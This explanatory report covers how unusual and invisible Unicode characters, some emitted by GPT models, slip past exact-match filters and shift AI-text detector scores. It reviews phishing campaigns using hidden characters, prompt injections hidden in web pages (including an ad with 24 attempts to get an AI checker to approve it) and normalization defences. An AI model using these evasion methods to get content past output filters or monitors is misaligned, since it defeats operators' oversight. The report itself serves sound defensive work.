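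OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", not a watermark. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's reported reply does not explain how this led to unusual spaces. Graders may have rewarded carefully typeset answers, or they may have ignored the difference between spaces, so that training did not discourage unusual spaces the model had started producing by chance.

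The placement of the characters fits OpenAI's account better than Rumi's. In *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*, a discussion on the technology site Hacker News, a commenter observed that all of Rumi's examples were in places where a careful typesetter might use a no-break space, such as "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion". A watermark that followed this rule would work badly. An essay without figures might carry no mark, and a French author or a scientific journal could produce the same marks without any AI. Anyone could also erase the mark by converting the characters to ordinary spaces. A deliberate watermark such as Innamark can be erased the same way, but it can use any gap between words.

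EU rules that require companies to mark AI-generated text took effect on August 2, 2026, and Anthropic was the first major lab to apply them, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company marks text through the choice between equally suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and adds no hidden characters. Someone with the secret key can check whether a long series of these choices fits the pattern. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely. Anthropic's method isn't evidence of what OpenAI did in 2025, but a company that can mark word choices has little reason to rely on spaces.

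### Later reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

The problem continued after o3 and o4-mini. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user named Patrik reported that the non-reasoning version of GPT-5 often wrote U+202F instead of an ordinary space. The character appeared in headings, table headers and sometimes running text, so its placement no longer followed typesetting rules. It also began to appear in older conversations that had never contained it. Another user saw the same problem and worked around it by adding an instruction to each prompt not to use the character.

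On Patrik's Mac, the narrow no-break space was about a fifth as wide as a normal space, which made the text very hard to read. Aragon Research had called the two spaces visually indistinguishable, and Hellmeier and colleagues had judged from the character's nominal width that it was not noticeable. The accounts probably differ because of fonts. The visible difference on Patrik's Mac also counts against the watermark theory, because users who can see a mark will complain about it and remove it.

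Patrik looked up the character in OpenAI's tokenizer and found that it has its own vocabulary entry, so the model can generate it in a single step, as it would a common word. One user in the discussion guessed, based on an article about Rumi's findings, that contaminated training data was the cause.

There is much less evidence about 2026 models. *Streamed web_search citations leaking citation markers into text output*, a forum post from August 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 left invisible markers around its web citations. The markers are private-use characters (U+E200 to U+E202), code points that the Unicode Consortium leaves for companies to use as they like. They are not spaces, so `\s` does not match them, and NFKC does not change them. When a program drops the markers, the citation labels between them stay visible in the text. Current models can evidently still output unexpected characters,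 but the post does not show how often they write narrow no-break spaces.

### How an accidental space gets past a filter

A company might try to keep its forecast for "FY 2025" out of its chatbot's answers by listing that phrase in an exact-match output filter. If the model puts a narrow no-break space (U+202F) between "FY" and "2025" instead of an ordinary space, the filter lets the answer through. This can happen even when the user asks an ordinary question and the model uses the character only out of typographic habit.

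If models put unusual spaces where typesetters do, accidental misses are most likely in numbers, which pattern filters for personal information search for. A pattern written with ordinary spaces could miss an NHS number in a model's answer, just as it would miss one in a typeset letter.

Other programs that read model output can fail in the same way. A search for "8.7 billion" in an archive of chatbot answers may return nothing even though the figure is there. An automatic grader that compares an answer with the reference "10 km" could mark a correct answer wrong, understating the model's ability. Normalizing both strings with NFKC before comparing them would prevent both failures.

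The risk of a miss grows with the number of spaces in the listed phrase. If the model writes an unusual space in a share *p* of all gaps, independently of one another, an exact-match filter misses a phrase with *g* gaps with this probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵍ

With *p* at 2 percent, the filter would miss a three-word phrase, which has two gaps, about 4 percent of the time. If an answer repeats the phrase, the filter has another chance to catch it, because it needs only one mention with ordinary spaces. Repetition helps little if a model tends to use the same kind of space throughout an answer. The forum reports don't give a value for *p* or describe any filter, search or grade that failed.

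Accidental bypasses should be rarer than successful attacks on the same filter, because nobody is choosing a space character to evade it or trying again after a block. They could still matter to an operator with millions of conversations, especially if the filter protects confidential data.

### What AI-text detectors measure

AI-text detectors check whether a model wrote a text, not whether the text contains forbidden content. Many run the text through their own language model, called the scoring model, and record how well it predicts each token. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

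The simplest method, log likelihood, averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the scoring model gave to the *n* tokens, in order. Predictable text scores close to zero. Suppose a passage has ten tokens with a log probability of −1 each, so its score is −1. If an extra space adds an eleventh token with a log probability of −9, the score falls to −19/11, or about −1.7, and the passage looks more like human writing.

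*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) studies a repair called clipping, which raises any value below a set floor to that floor. With a floor of −4, the same passage would score −14/11, or about −1.3. Clipping also removes some real evidence of human authorship, since people sometimes choose unexpected words.

### Extra spaces and zero-width spaces in English text

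Li, Chakraborty and Tewari tested seven detectors on RAID, a public benchmark of human and machine-written texts in eight categories, including news, recipes and poetry. RAID includes each machine-written text in its original form and in eleven altered forms. One alteration adds ordinary spaces between tokens, sometimes several in the same place, and another adds zero-width spaces between characters.

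The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 5 percent of human texts. They measured the share of 5,149 machine-written texts that the detector caught in each form. In the table, "surprise" means the negative log probability of a token.

| Detector | What it measures | Unaltered | Extra spaces | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | Average log probability | 61.3% | 37.7% | 100.0% |
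| Rank | Each token's place in the scoring model's list of guesses | 47.9% | 31.9% | 66.6% |
| Log rank | The same on a logarithmic scale | 63.8% | 45.8% | 99.7% |
| LRR | Surprise divided by log rank | 66.1% | 63.1% | 78.9% |
| Entropy | The scoring model's uncertainty before each token | 34.7% | 21.9% | 100.0% |
| Entropy gap | Surprise minus uncertainty | 75.1% | 55.8% | 45.6% |
| Binoculars | Surprise relative to a baseline from two models | 80.0% | 70.1% | 99.1% |

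Extra spaces lowered detection for all seven detectors, by 3 to 24 percentage points. The result for Binoculars matches RAID's published figure for the same alteration. Zero-width spaces raised detection for six of the seven, often to nearly 100 percent, and lowered it for the entropy gap.

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari measured how much each alteration changed the text. They counted the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the altered version, then divided by the length of the longer one. The median edit rate was 12.4 percent for extra spaces and 98.4 percent for zero-width spaces. A person would see the same words in both cases, but hardly any of the original tokens remained after the zero-width insertions.

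The insertions also added many tokens to the texts, and the detectors scored at most 512 tokens of each text. This limit truncated 99.4 percent of the zero-width samples, compared with 5.2 percent of the unaltered texts. If every visible character and every insertion took one token, the detectors would have scored about 256 visible characters of each truncated sample, or some forty English words. The scores in the zero-width column are therefore based mostly on the openings of the texts.

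Repetition is a likely reason for the high detection rates. Once a zero-width space has followed every letter for a line or two, the scoring model can predict the next space almost with certainty. If the letters have an average log probability of −1.4 and the inserted spaces are close to 0, the whole text averages about −0.7, which looks more machine-like than the −1 in the earlier example.

This explanation would also apply to human writing. A detector that flags 100 percent of machine-written texts with zero-width spaces may be responding to the spaces, regardless of who wrote the text. The benchmark's human texts were unaltered, so the 5 percent false-alarm rate does not measure how often the detector would flag a student's own essay with the same spaces inserted.

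Clipping helped some detectors much more than others against extra spaces, even though the researchers tuned it for that alteration. Detection rose by 24 percentage points for rank and 4 for LRR, but by less than 1 point for each of the other detectors. Part of the gain for rank was unrelated to spacing, because clipping also raised its detection of unaltered texts from 47.9 to 65.4 percent.

The study also includes a theorem on when editing makes detection impossible. In its model, an editor replaces each machine-written token with probability *ε* and can choose any replacement. For each human writer, the researchers find the token whose machine probability exceeds that writer's probability by the largest ratio. *D*₀ is the logarithm of the smallest such ratio among all the writers. No detector can work reliably if:

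*ε* ≥ 1 − e^(−*D*₀)

If the smallest ratio is 2, replacing half the tokens is enough. The theorem concerns an editor who picks replacements to imitate a human writer. Zero-width spaces between letters do not resemble anyone's writing, so the theorem is consistent with the zero-width results, where nearly every token changed and most detectors did better.

RAID's machine-written texts come from older models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Text from newer models may be easier or harder to predict, so the percentages may not apply to it.

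### Extra spaces in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil

In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on three Indian languages, using machine-written texts from GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. One of their seven alterations added ordinary spaces to the existing gaps between words, leaving the words whole. The program added about one space for every five gaps and could choose the same gap twice. In a text with 300 gaps, it would add 60 spaces and widen about 54 gaps.

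The next table gives AUROC scores as percentages. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one, so 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Each cell shows the score for unaltered text, then the score with extra spaces.

| Detector | Telugu | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 83.5 → 65.3 | 61.8 → 61.8 | 84.1 → 74.9 |
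| Binoculars | 86.2 → 56.6 | 76.0 → 76.0 | 89.9 → 81.3 |
| LRR | 55.1 → 63.6 | 77.7 → 77.7 | 47.1 → 46.8 |
| Log likelihood | 84.9 → 71.9 | 75.6 → 67.6 | 80.4 → 67.6 |
| Log rank | 83.6 → 72.0 | 77.0 → 77.0 | 77.9 → 65.7 |

In Telugu and Tamil, extra spaces weakened every detector except LRR, which already performed close to chance. In Telugu, Binoculars lost almost all its ability to tell human text from machine text.

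The Hindi results may contain an error. Four of the five detectors appear unaffected by extra spaces, but their scores are identical, to two decimal places, to averages that Devalla and colleagues report elsewhere for unaltered Hindi text. Log likelihood and log rank also use the same scoring model's predictions for the same tokens, so a change that lowers one by 8 points would normally move the other at least slightly. These results are therefore poor evidence that Hindi protects detectors from altered spacing.

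The other three detectors were language models that the researchers had trained on labelled examples of human and machine-written text. Their AUROC stayed above 98 in all three languages, but AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks machine-written texts above human ones, and a detector in practical use also needs a threshold. In Tamil, the larger of two detectors based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, still had an AUROC of 99.97 with extra spaces. Its F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms at a fixed threshold, fell from 94.2 to 71.7 because the detector's scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

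### Filters for disallowed output

Both studies added characters to the text, either ordinary spaces or, in RAID, zero-width ones. A narrow no-break space written by GPT-5 instead replaces an ordinary space. NFKC would turn it back into U+0020, but would leave two consecutive ordinary spaces unchanged. Neither study reports separate results for substituted spaces, and their effect on a detector is hard to predict. A few rare characters could make a text look less predictable and therefore more human, but a regular pattern of them could have the opposite effect, as the zero-width spaces seem to have had.

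The detection rates are also weak evidence of whether a filter would catch a disallowed answer. An authorship detector measures how predictable the text is, which changing a space can directly alter. A guard classifier checks for signs of a forbidden subject, and those may survive if the words remain readable. An exact-match filter, such as a word list, fails if one code point differs. A narrow no-break space could therefore defeat a word list while barely affecting a guard classifier.

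The tests of guard classifiers described earlier used prompts and tweets, not model answers. A chatbot's answer is often much longer than a prompt, so one changed space would make up a smaller part of what the classifier reads. A longer answer is also more likely to exceed an output filter's token limit. If the filter stops reading at that limit, as the detectors in the RAID test did, characters that take up extra tokens leave more of the answer unchecked. Operators can test whether their filter checks a long answer in parts or ignores everything past the limit.

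## Observed use against deployed filters

Phishing emails have contained invisible characters since at least 2010, and in 2018 attackers used them to get links past Microsoft's email checks. A much larger campaign in February 2026 used an invisible character from Unicode's Tags block, but other checks flagged nearly all of its messages. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an attacker using any space character to defeat a filter on a language model. Such cases would be hard to notice and companies might not publish them, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none have occurred.

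### Invisible characters in email, 2010 to 2021

Email filters, much like the filters around chatbots, search for listed words and patterns and use trained classifiers. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, tend to repeat words such as "password". Their senders need people to read those words but don't want filters to detect them.

In *An unusual "shy z-wasp" phishing*, Kopriva (2025) traces attackers' use of the soft hyphen (U+00AD) back to at least 2010. Kopriva writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, whose security specialists publish daily notes on new threats.

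In November 2018 the email security company Avanan found phishing emails with zero-width characters in the middle of their links. Microsoft's Office 365 did not recognise the altered text as a web address, so it did not look up the site's reputation or apply Safe Links, which checks a link's destination when someone clicks on it. The links still worked, and one led to a copy of Chase Bank's login page.

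Avanan demonstrated the flaw by sending the same malicious link to an Office 365 inbox twice, once with the characters and once without. Few later reports include such a comparison. Avanan says Microsoft fixed the flaw on January 9, 2019, and SecurityWeek's *Phishers Use Zero-Width Spaces to Bypass Office 365 Protections* repeats Avanan's dates. Avanan sells a product that scans email after Microsoft's filters, so it had a commercial interest in the story. It saw the method used against more than 90 percent of its Office 365 customers, but this figure is for attempts, not successful attacks.

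Avanan named the attack Z-WASP after the zero-width space (U+200B), but the links contained the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C). A filter that deleted only U+200B would not have repaired the links.

In August 2021 Microsoft reported a steady rise in emails containing the soft hyphen or the word joiner (U+2060), an invisible character that prevents a line break. Attackers inserted these characters into keywords in subject lines and message text, and some campaigns put them in every word. One email had them in a link labelled "Keep current Password". Another had soft hyphens between the letters of its heading. A reader could see them only by narrowing the window until the heading broke across lines.

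Microsoft cautioned that neither character is harmful in itself. It did not publish how many messages got past a filter because of them, so the rise is stronger evidence that attackers thought the method was worth trying than that it worked. Microsoft also described a July 2021 campaign that broke up keywords with ordinary letters in font size zero. Deleting invisible Unicode characters would not restore those keywords, because only the email's formatting hides the extra letters.

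### Soft hyphens in subject lines

By 2025 invisible characters were common in the text of phishing emails but apparently still rare in subject lines. In January Kopriva examined an email with zero-width joiners in its title and soft hyphens everywhere else, the first time he had noticed both in one message. In October, as he describes in *A phishing with invisible characters in the subject line* (2025), he found soft hyphens in a subject line warning that the recipient's password was about to expire. Outlook displayed the subject oddly in its message list but normally in the opened email.

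The subject line also arrived in two pieces. Email programs can encode a subject that contains characters outside ASCII, and the sender can split the encoded text. A filter would have to decode both pieces, join them and delete the soft hyphens before it could find the whole phrase. Kopriva believes the sender combined the splitting and the soft hyphens to get past automatic checks.

In a quick search, Kopriva found only one earlier mention of invisible characters in subject lines, Microsoft's account from 2021. Ullrich (2025) also described the use in subject lines as new on the Storm Center's podcast the next day. Each of Kopriva's two reports rests on a single email sent to the center's own mailbox. He does not say which filters, if any, had checked the emails, so they are evidence of attempts to get past filters but not of a filter failing.

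### A search for hidden AI instructions

An AI assistant that summarises someone's inbox reads whatever strangers send, so email can carry prompt injections. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a search by Microsoft's security researchers for emails that did this using ASCII smuggling, which hides text by writing it in Unicode's Tags block (U+E0000 to U+E007F). The block has an invisible counterpart for every printable ASCII character, such as U+E0041 for A. It was originally meant for marking the language of a text, but this use is now largely obsolete.

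The researchers wrote a signature, a rule that flags messages with a particular feature. The first version flagged any message containing a character from the Tags block, and it kept flagging legitimate email. All of these false alarms contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which use tag characters to identify the country. The Welsh flag consists of seven code points:

| Position | Code point | Function |
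|---|---|---|
| 1 | U+1F3F4 | Black flag |
| 2 | U+E0067 | Invisible g |
| 3 | U+E0062 | Invisible b |
| 4 | U+E0077 | Invisible w |
| 5 | U+E006C | Invisible l |
| 6 | U+E0073 | Invisible s |
| 7 | U+E007F | End of the sequence |

An email about a Welsh rugby match could therefore trigger the signature. Even after the researchers excluded the three flags, most matches were harmless. They came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers sending each other test messages. These matches gave the team a baseline for spotting a sudden increase, which came on February 9, 2026.

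| Date in 2026 | Messages matching the signature |
|---|---|
| February 8 | About 21,000 |
| February 9 | More than 1.3 million |
| February 11 | More than 2.3 million |
| February 26 | 2.37 million, the highest daily total |
| Late March | Roughly 80% fewer per weekday |
| After May 15 | A sharp drop, then low numbers until mid-June |

February 8 was a Sunday, when less email of most kinds goes out, so comparing it with Monday slightly exaggerates the change. The caption of Microsoft's chart also describes the earlier baseline as in the low thousands, which does not fit well with 21,000. But even a baseline of 21,000 implies a rise of about sixtyfold, far more than a normal difference between a Sunday and a Monday.

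TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out that Microsoft gives two peak dates, February 11 and February 26. These are probably compatible, because the chart with the earlier peak covers only a week on either side of February 9 and would not include the higher total on February 26.

### Split words instead of hidden messages

Kochavi and Wolstencroft looked at a sample of the flagged messages and found offers of business loans and credit lines, with no instructions to an AI system. The sender had inserted a single tag space (U+E0020) inside financial words such as "funding". The recipient would still see the normal word, but a filter comparing code points would find eight characters in "funding" instead of seven.

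The tag space is invisible and, despite its name, leaves no gap. In this campaign it worked like a zero-width space inserted inside a word. The researchers suspect that the sender mainly wanted to confuse trained classifiers, whose tokenizers may split an altered word into unfamiliar pieces.

On the first day, the messages came from 148 finance-themed domains (the part of a sender's address after the @ sign). Such domains accounted for about 96 percent of everything the signature flagged. The sender relayed the messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing platform, and over two measured weeks about 92 percent came from one block of 256 network addresses. Volume almost vanished every weekend and returned on Monday, which suggests automatic scheduling. These patterns point to one operation, so the millions of messages are weak evidence of how many attackers use the method.

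The operation did not depend on tag characters. According to TNW, the security company Fortra had described it in September 2025, when the operation was sending AI-written phishing emails to applicants for US Small Business Administration loans. It continued after the tag characters disappeared. The sender may have dropped them because they did not help, but Microsoft's data are not enough to confirm this.

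### Whether the tag character helped the sender

Microsoft Defender for Office 365 flagged more than 99 percent of the messages using methods that did not need to detect the tag characters. It checks the reputation of senders and links, verifies where a message came from, looks for imitations of known brands, and runs trained spam and phishing classifiers. Defender can also turn a message into an image and read the visible words from it, which avoids the stored code points.

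If the same share applied on the busiest day, fewer than 24,000 of the 2.37 million messages got past those parts. The tag-character signature or another check may have caught some of these, so the number that reached an inbox could be much smaller.

TNW concludes that the evasion failed. That is fair for Defender as a whole, but the tag character may still have defeated an individual filter. For example, a link check could have blocked an altered message that had already passed a word list. Microsoft did not publish separate results for each part of Defender or compare the messages with copies that lacked the tag character. An email service or chatbot that relied mainly on a word list might have done much worse.

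ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that messages altered with tag characters receive "the same moderation verdicts as their unobfuscated equivalents" in its own system, and that it treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious. The company did not give the number of messages it tested or the verdicts. Equal verdicts could mean that its system blocked both versions or allowed both. The campaign sent millions of messages through the platform, so ActiveCampaign's moderation evidently allowed a great many of them. The company's statement suggests that those messages would have got through without the tag characters too.

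### What a signature can count

Microsoft's telemetry, the data its deployed products send back about what they process, covers far more messages than any laboratory test. But this signature finds only tag characters, so it would miss an email that replaced every ordinary space with a no-break space. The chart would show the same drop if the sender had switched from the tag space to the soft hyphen on May 15. The researchers also did not read every flagged message, so their sample could have missed a few hidden AI instructions.

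Outsiders also can't easily repeat the count. Microsoft published search queries for its customers, but the queries run in a tool that doesn't give access to the text of an email. They look instead for the campaign's finance-themed domains and sending pattern.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports about 8.3 billion phishing threats by email in the first quarter of 2026, with 2.9 billion in January and 2.6 billion in March. That leaves about 2.8 billion for February, or an average of 100 million a day. If both reports count messages the same way, the campaign on its busiest day made up about 2.4 percent of the phishing email Microsoft detected.

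Kochavi and Wolstencroft call tag characters a high-confidence sign of abuse because the characters are so rare in ordinary email, but the sign's reliability depends on whether a campaign is under way. Before February 9, most messages that matched the signature were harmless, even with flag emoji excluded. For a precise rule, the researchers recommend looking for tag characters and finance-themed senders together.

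A similar signature for no-break spaces would be almost useless on its own, because they are common in ordinary writing. Microsoft includes the no-break space in a list of characters that spammers have long used to break up keywords, but gives no example or count. That mention is the only evidence in these email reports of attackers using a space that shows as a gap, and it does not show how often the method works.

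### Reports involving language models

Most public examples of altered text getting past a language model's filter, including the extra spaces that defeated Meta's first Prompt Guard, are demonstrations by researchers. A confirmed incident would require an attacker to send altered text to a deployed filter, and the filter to miss it because of the alteration.

The closest thing to an incident is a scam advertisement that Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in December 2025. The web page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. One method put zero-width characters between letters so that a filter searching for particular phrases would miss them. Others used text at font size zero, Cyrillic look-alike letters and commands in several languages.

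Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an ad-checking system in real use. Even if this page had succeeded, it would be hard to tell which of the 24 attempts was responsible.

Unit 42 also classified the prompt injections it had detected on the web by how they tried to get around a model's safeguards. Persuasion, such as a false claim of authority, accounted for 85.2 percent. The next four methods made up 12.7 percent and did not include invisible characters, which leaves at most 2.1 percent of those detected. Injections with invisible characters may be harder to detect, in which case their true share would be higher.

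The largest survey of prompt injections on the web may undercount those altered with unusual spaces or invisible characters, as an exact-match filter would. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They considered trained detectors but found them too resource-intensive to run on so many pages. They describe no step that converts unusual spaces or deletes invisible characters before the search, so it would probably have missed a page whose only listed phrase contained a no-break space.

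Khodayari and colleagues then checked the matches, including some from two other search services, and confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 as real injections. This check removed false alarms, such as articles about prompt injection, but could not recover pages that the search had missed. Google's 2026 scan of web pages also produced false alarms from educational material. That scan also began with known injection patterns, according to SecurityWeek, so it too could have missed altered phrases.

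An injection that gets past a filter may still have no effect. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, and the models followed the injected instructions at most 8 percent of the time. The highest rate was for smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

The closest match among security advisories concerns Bleach, a Mozilla Python library that removes dangerous code from web content. *GHSA-8RFP-98V4-MMR6* (CVE Reports, 2026) explains that versions up to 6.3.0 can fail to recognise a forbidden type of link if it contains invisible or whitespace characters. The advisory, which has the lowest possible severity score (0.0), confirms that unusual spaces can still defeat a check in widely used software, but Bleach does not filter a language model's prompts or answers.

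Operators could miss real incidents because a filter that fails to recognise a phrase allows the message and records it like any other allowed message. An operator who stores prompts could look for such misses by replacing unusual spaces with ordinary ones, deleting invisible characters and running the filter again. Prompts that the filter allowed the first time but blocked the second would be worth examining, though some could be innocent messages copied from a typeset document.

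## Tests of normalization and other repairs

A filter can undo most changes to a text's spacing by cleaning the text before checking it. Cleaning raised one AI-text detector's catch rate for passages with zero-width spaces from 74 to 97 percent, and it cut the success rate of instructions hidden with zero-width characters from 23 to 8 percent. The model must receive the same cleaned text that the filter checked to close the gap between what the filter checks and what the model reads. Cleaning can damage Persian text and some emoji, and it does not stop an injection written in plain words.

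### The repair in four steps

Suppose a message contains "Blue Heron" with a no-break space and a zero-width space between the words, and a filter lists the name with an ordinary space. A program that repairs the message should:

1. replace every unusual visible space with U+0020;
2. delete, keep or report each invisible character according to a written rule;
3. compare the result with the filter's entry, cleaned in the same way;
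4. send the model that result instead of the original message.

| Stage | Code points between "Blue" and "Heron" | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | U+00A0, U+200B | No |
| After step 1 | U+0020, U+200B | No |
| After step 2 | U+0020 | Yes |

NFKC can do most of step 1, but a short list of replacements does the same job without changing fractions or superscripts.

Step 2 needs a written rule because some invisible characters, such as the zero-width non-joiner in Persian, belong in normal text. The rule can depend on the neighbouring characters. For example, it can keep a non-joiner between two Persian letters and delete it between two Latin ones.

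The order of the operations also matters. If a text has a zero-width space between two ordinary spaces, and the program merges repeated spaces before deleting the zero-width space, two ordinary spaces remain and a phrase with one space won't match. Deleting before merging leaves one space. Deletion can also bring an accent next to the letter it belongs to, so the program should apply Unicode normalization after deleting characters, even if it has already done so.

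### When one removal pass is not enough

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains why deleting invisible characters in a single pass can leave some behind. Java stores each character from the Tags block as two units, called surrogates. When a program deletes a pair, the units on either side of it become adjacent and may form a new pair. Similarly, deleting "xy" once from "xxyy" leaves "xy".

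AWS recommends repeating the removal until a pass changes nothing, and also deleting any unpaired surrogates. The loop always ends because every pass that deletes something shortens the text. Python stores whole code points, so the Python version needs only one pass. AWS provides sample code but does not report how often the problem occurs in real traffic.

The Java sample looks for unpaired surrogates by examining only the last sixteen bits of each code point, so it would also delete some rare Chinese characters, as well as symbols from Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages.

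### Checking one version and forwarding another

An operator might clean a copy of each message for the filter and send the model the original, to preserve the user's typography. The next table shows the result for two harmless messages. One contains "Blue Heron", a name the operator has listed, with a no-break space. The other asks for the capital of France and includes an instruction in invisible tag characters to answer in Italian. Cleaning replaces the no-break space and deletes the tag characters.

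| Filter checks | Model receives | "Blue Heron" | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Filter misses it | Model may follow it |
| Original | Cleaned | Filter misses it, and the model receives the listed phrase exactly | Gone before the model reads the message |
| Cleaned | Original | Filter blocks it | Filter has nothing to find, but the model may follow it |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | Filter blocks it | Gone before the filter and the model |

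The third design would pass a test that used only listed phrases, but whatever its cleaning step deletes still reaches the model unchecked. The last design closes both gaps.

Sending the model cleaned text also makes any remaining evasion more effective. A weak model may fail to read a request full of zero-width spaces but can read it once they are removed. If the filter still misses the cleaned request, *R* (the share of missed texts that the model understands) will be close to 1. Cleaning therefore doesn't make up for a filter that performs poorly on ordinary text.

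Giving the filter and the model the same text poses a practical problem. Reliable matching may require converting the text to lowercase letters and plain punctuation, which would spoil a recipe or a program that a user wants the model to edit. Two levels of cleaning can solve this.

### The soft and hard rules of Institutional Books

Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, used two levels of cleaning for 983,004 scanned volumes in about 250 languages. They applied "soft" rules to the text they published. They also computed a "hard" version for comparisons, such as finding pages scanned twice, but never stored it.

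| Feature | Soft rules | Hard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization form | NFC | NFKC |
| Fifteen unusual spaces | Changed to U+0020 | Changed to U+0020 |
| Zero-width space | Deleted | Deleted |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Kept | Kept |
| Soft hyphen | Kept | Deleted |
| Curly quotes and long dashes | Kept | Changed to keyboard characters |
| Superscript ² | Kept | Changed to 2 |
| Line breaks | Kept | Changed to ordinary spaces |

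A chatbot operator could send the model the soft version and compare the hard version with a word list. This is safe if the hard rules only merge different forms of the same visible text. Soft hyphens are an exception, because the hard rules delete them and the soft rules keep them. The operator would need to delete them from both versions or check for them separately.

Neither set of rules mentions tag characters or the word joiner, both of which have appeared in phishing emails. The omission is reasonable for library books, whose authors were not trying to get past a filter. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security framework for personal AI assistants. Its prompt sanitizer also deletes the word joiner, the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner, so it would misspell Persian prompts that the Institutional Books rules leave intact.

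Cleaning is fast enough that processing time is not a serious objection. Lowry-Duda and colleagues applied the soft rules in about 0.17 seconds per volume on one processor core, and a chat message is far shorter than a book.

### Normalizing training data and incoming text

Another question is whether to normalize the examples used to train a filter. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, tested this on an AI-text detector. They trained one version on original texts and another on normalized texts, then ran each with and without normalizing the incoming text (normalizing at inference). The test used 672,000 passages from RAID, the benchmark of human and machine-written text described earlier, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the human passages.

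| Training texts | Incoming text | Machine-written passages caught, all forms | Machine-written passages caught, unaltered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Original | 79.5% | 95.3% |
| Original | Original | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Original | Normalized | 96.6% | 97.0% |

Nearly all the differences come from two of the benchmark's alterations, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. The detector in the first row caught 1.1 percent of passages with zero-width spaces. Training on original texts raised this to 73.8 percent, and also normalizing the incoming text raised it to 97.0 percent, the same rate as for unaltered passages.

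Normalizing the training data hurt the detector because the routine removal of duplicates then deleted many of the altered texts. RAID contains each text in several altered forms, and normalization turned three of them (look-alike letters, zero-width spaces and extra spaces) back into the original. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4 percent. The detector was therefore tested on zero-width spaces without having been trained on any. The same would probably happen with guard classifiers, but Mady and colleagues did not test any.

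Normalizing at inference lowered detection by 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points in nine of the benchmark's twelve categories. The researchers trained each configuration only once. Three runs of a single configuration with different random starting points varied by up to 10.7 points, so chance could easily explain the 2-point gap between the last two rows, but not the jump from 1 to 97 percent.

The procedure is much harsher than the soft rules for books. It replaces look-alike letters, reduces é to e, deletes all format control characters and merges repeated spaces. All the tests used English, where these losses matter least. An illustration shows the procedure turning zero-width spaces between words into ordinary spaces. The steps described would instead delete the zero-width spaces and join the words, so the illustration overstates what the procedure repairs.

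Mady and colleagues also tried the same normalization with Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that has a different tokenizer and needs no training on labelled examples. Its AUROC on text with zero-width spaces rose from 60.4 to 87.5 percent.

Cleaning also protects human writers from false flags. Earlier tests on RAID left open whether detectors that flagged nearly all machine-written text with zero-width spaces would also flag human writing. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 98.5 percent of human texts after zero-width characters were inserted, and 1.0 percent after cleaning. Cleaning restored 97 percent of the altered documents byte for byte.

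More thorough cleaning sometimes gave worse results. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compares a table of 47 look-alike pairs with the Unicode Consortium's full list of look-alikes. The full list removed 98.0 percent of the substituted letters and the short table 61.8 percent, but only the short table restored detection. The full list also changed 15 percent of the unaltered RAID documents, compared with 3 percent for the short table, and increased false accusations against human writers for four of nine detectors.

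### Tests on web pages and product listings

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested whether cleaning stops indirect prompt injection. They built 6,200 pages styled as social media posts, with instructions hidden in five kinds of places. An application retrieved the pages to answer questions, and an automatic checker recorded how often the model followed an injected instruction. Their Unicode normalization combined NFKC with the removal of control characters, and the second step must have removed the zero-width characters.

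| Hiding place | No defence | Unicode normalization | HTML cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% | 23.0% | 4.2% |
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 29.3% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 5.1% |

The last column shows results when the model must also cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. Normalization cut the success rate of zero-width injections by two thirds but barely affected the other four types, so the average success rate across all five fell only from 24.9 to 21.3 percent. Normalization added about 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of one second.

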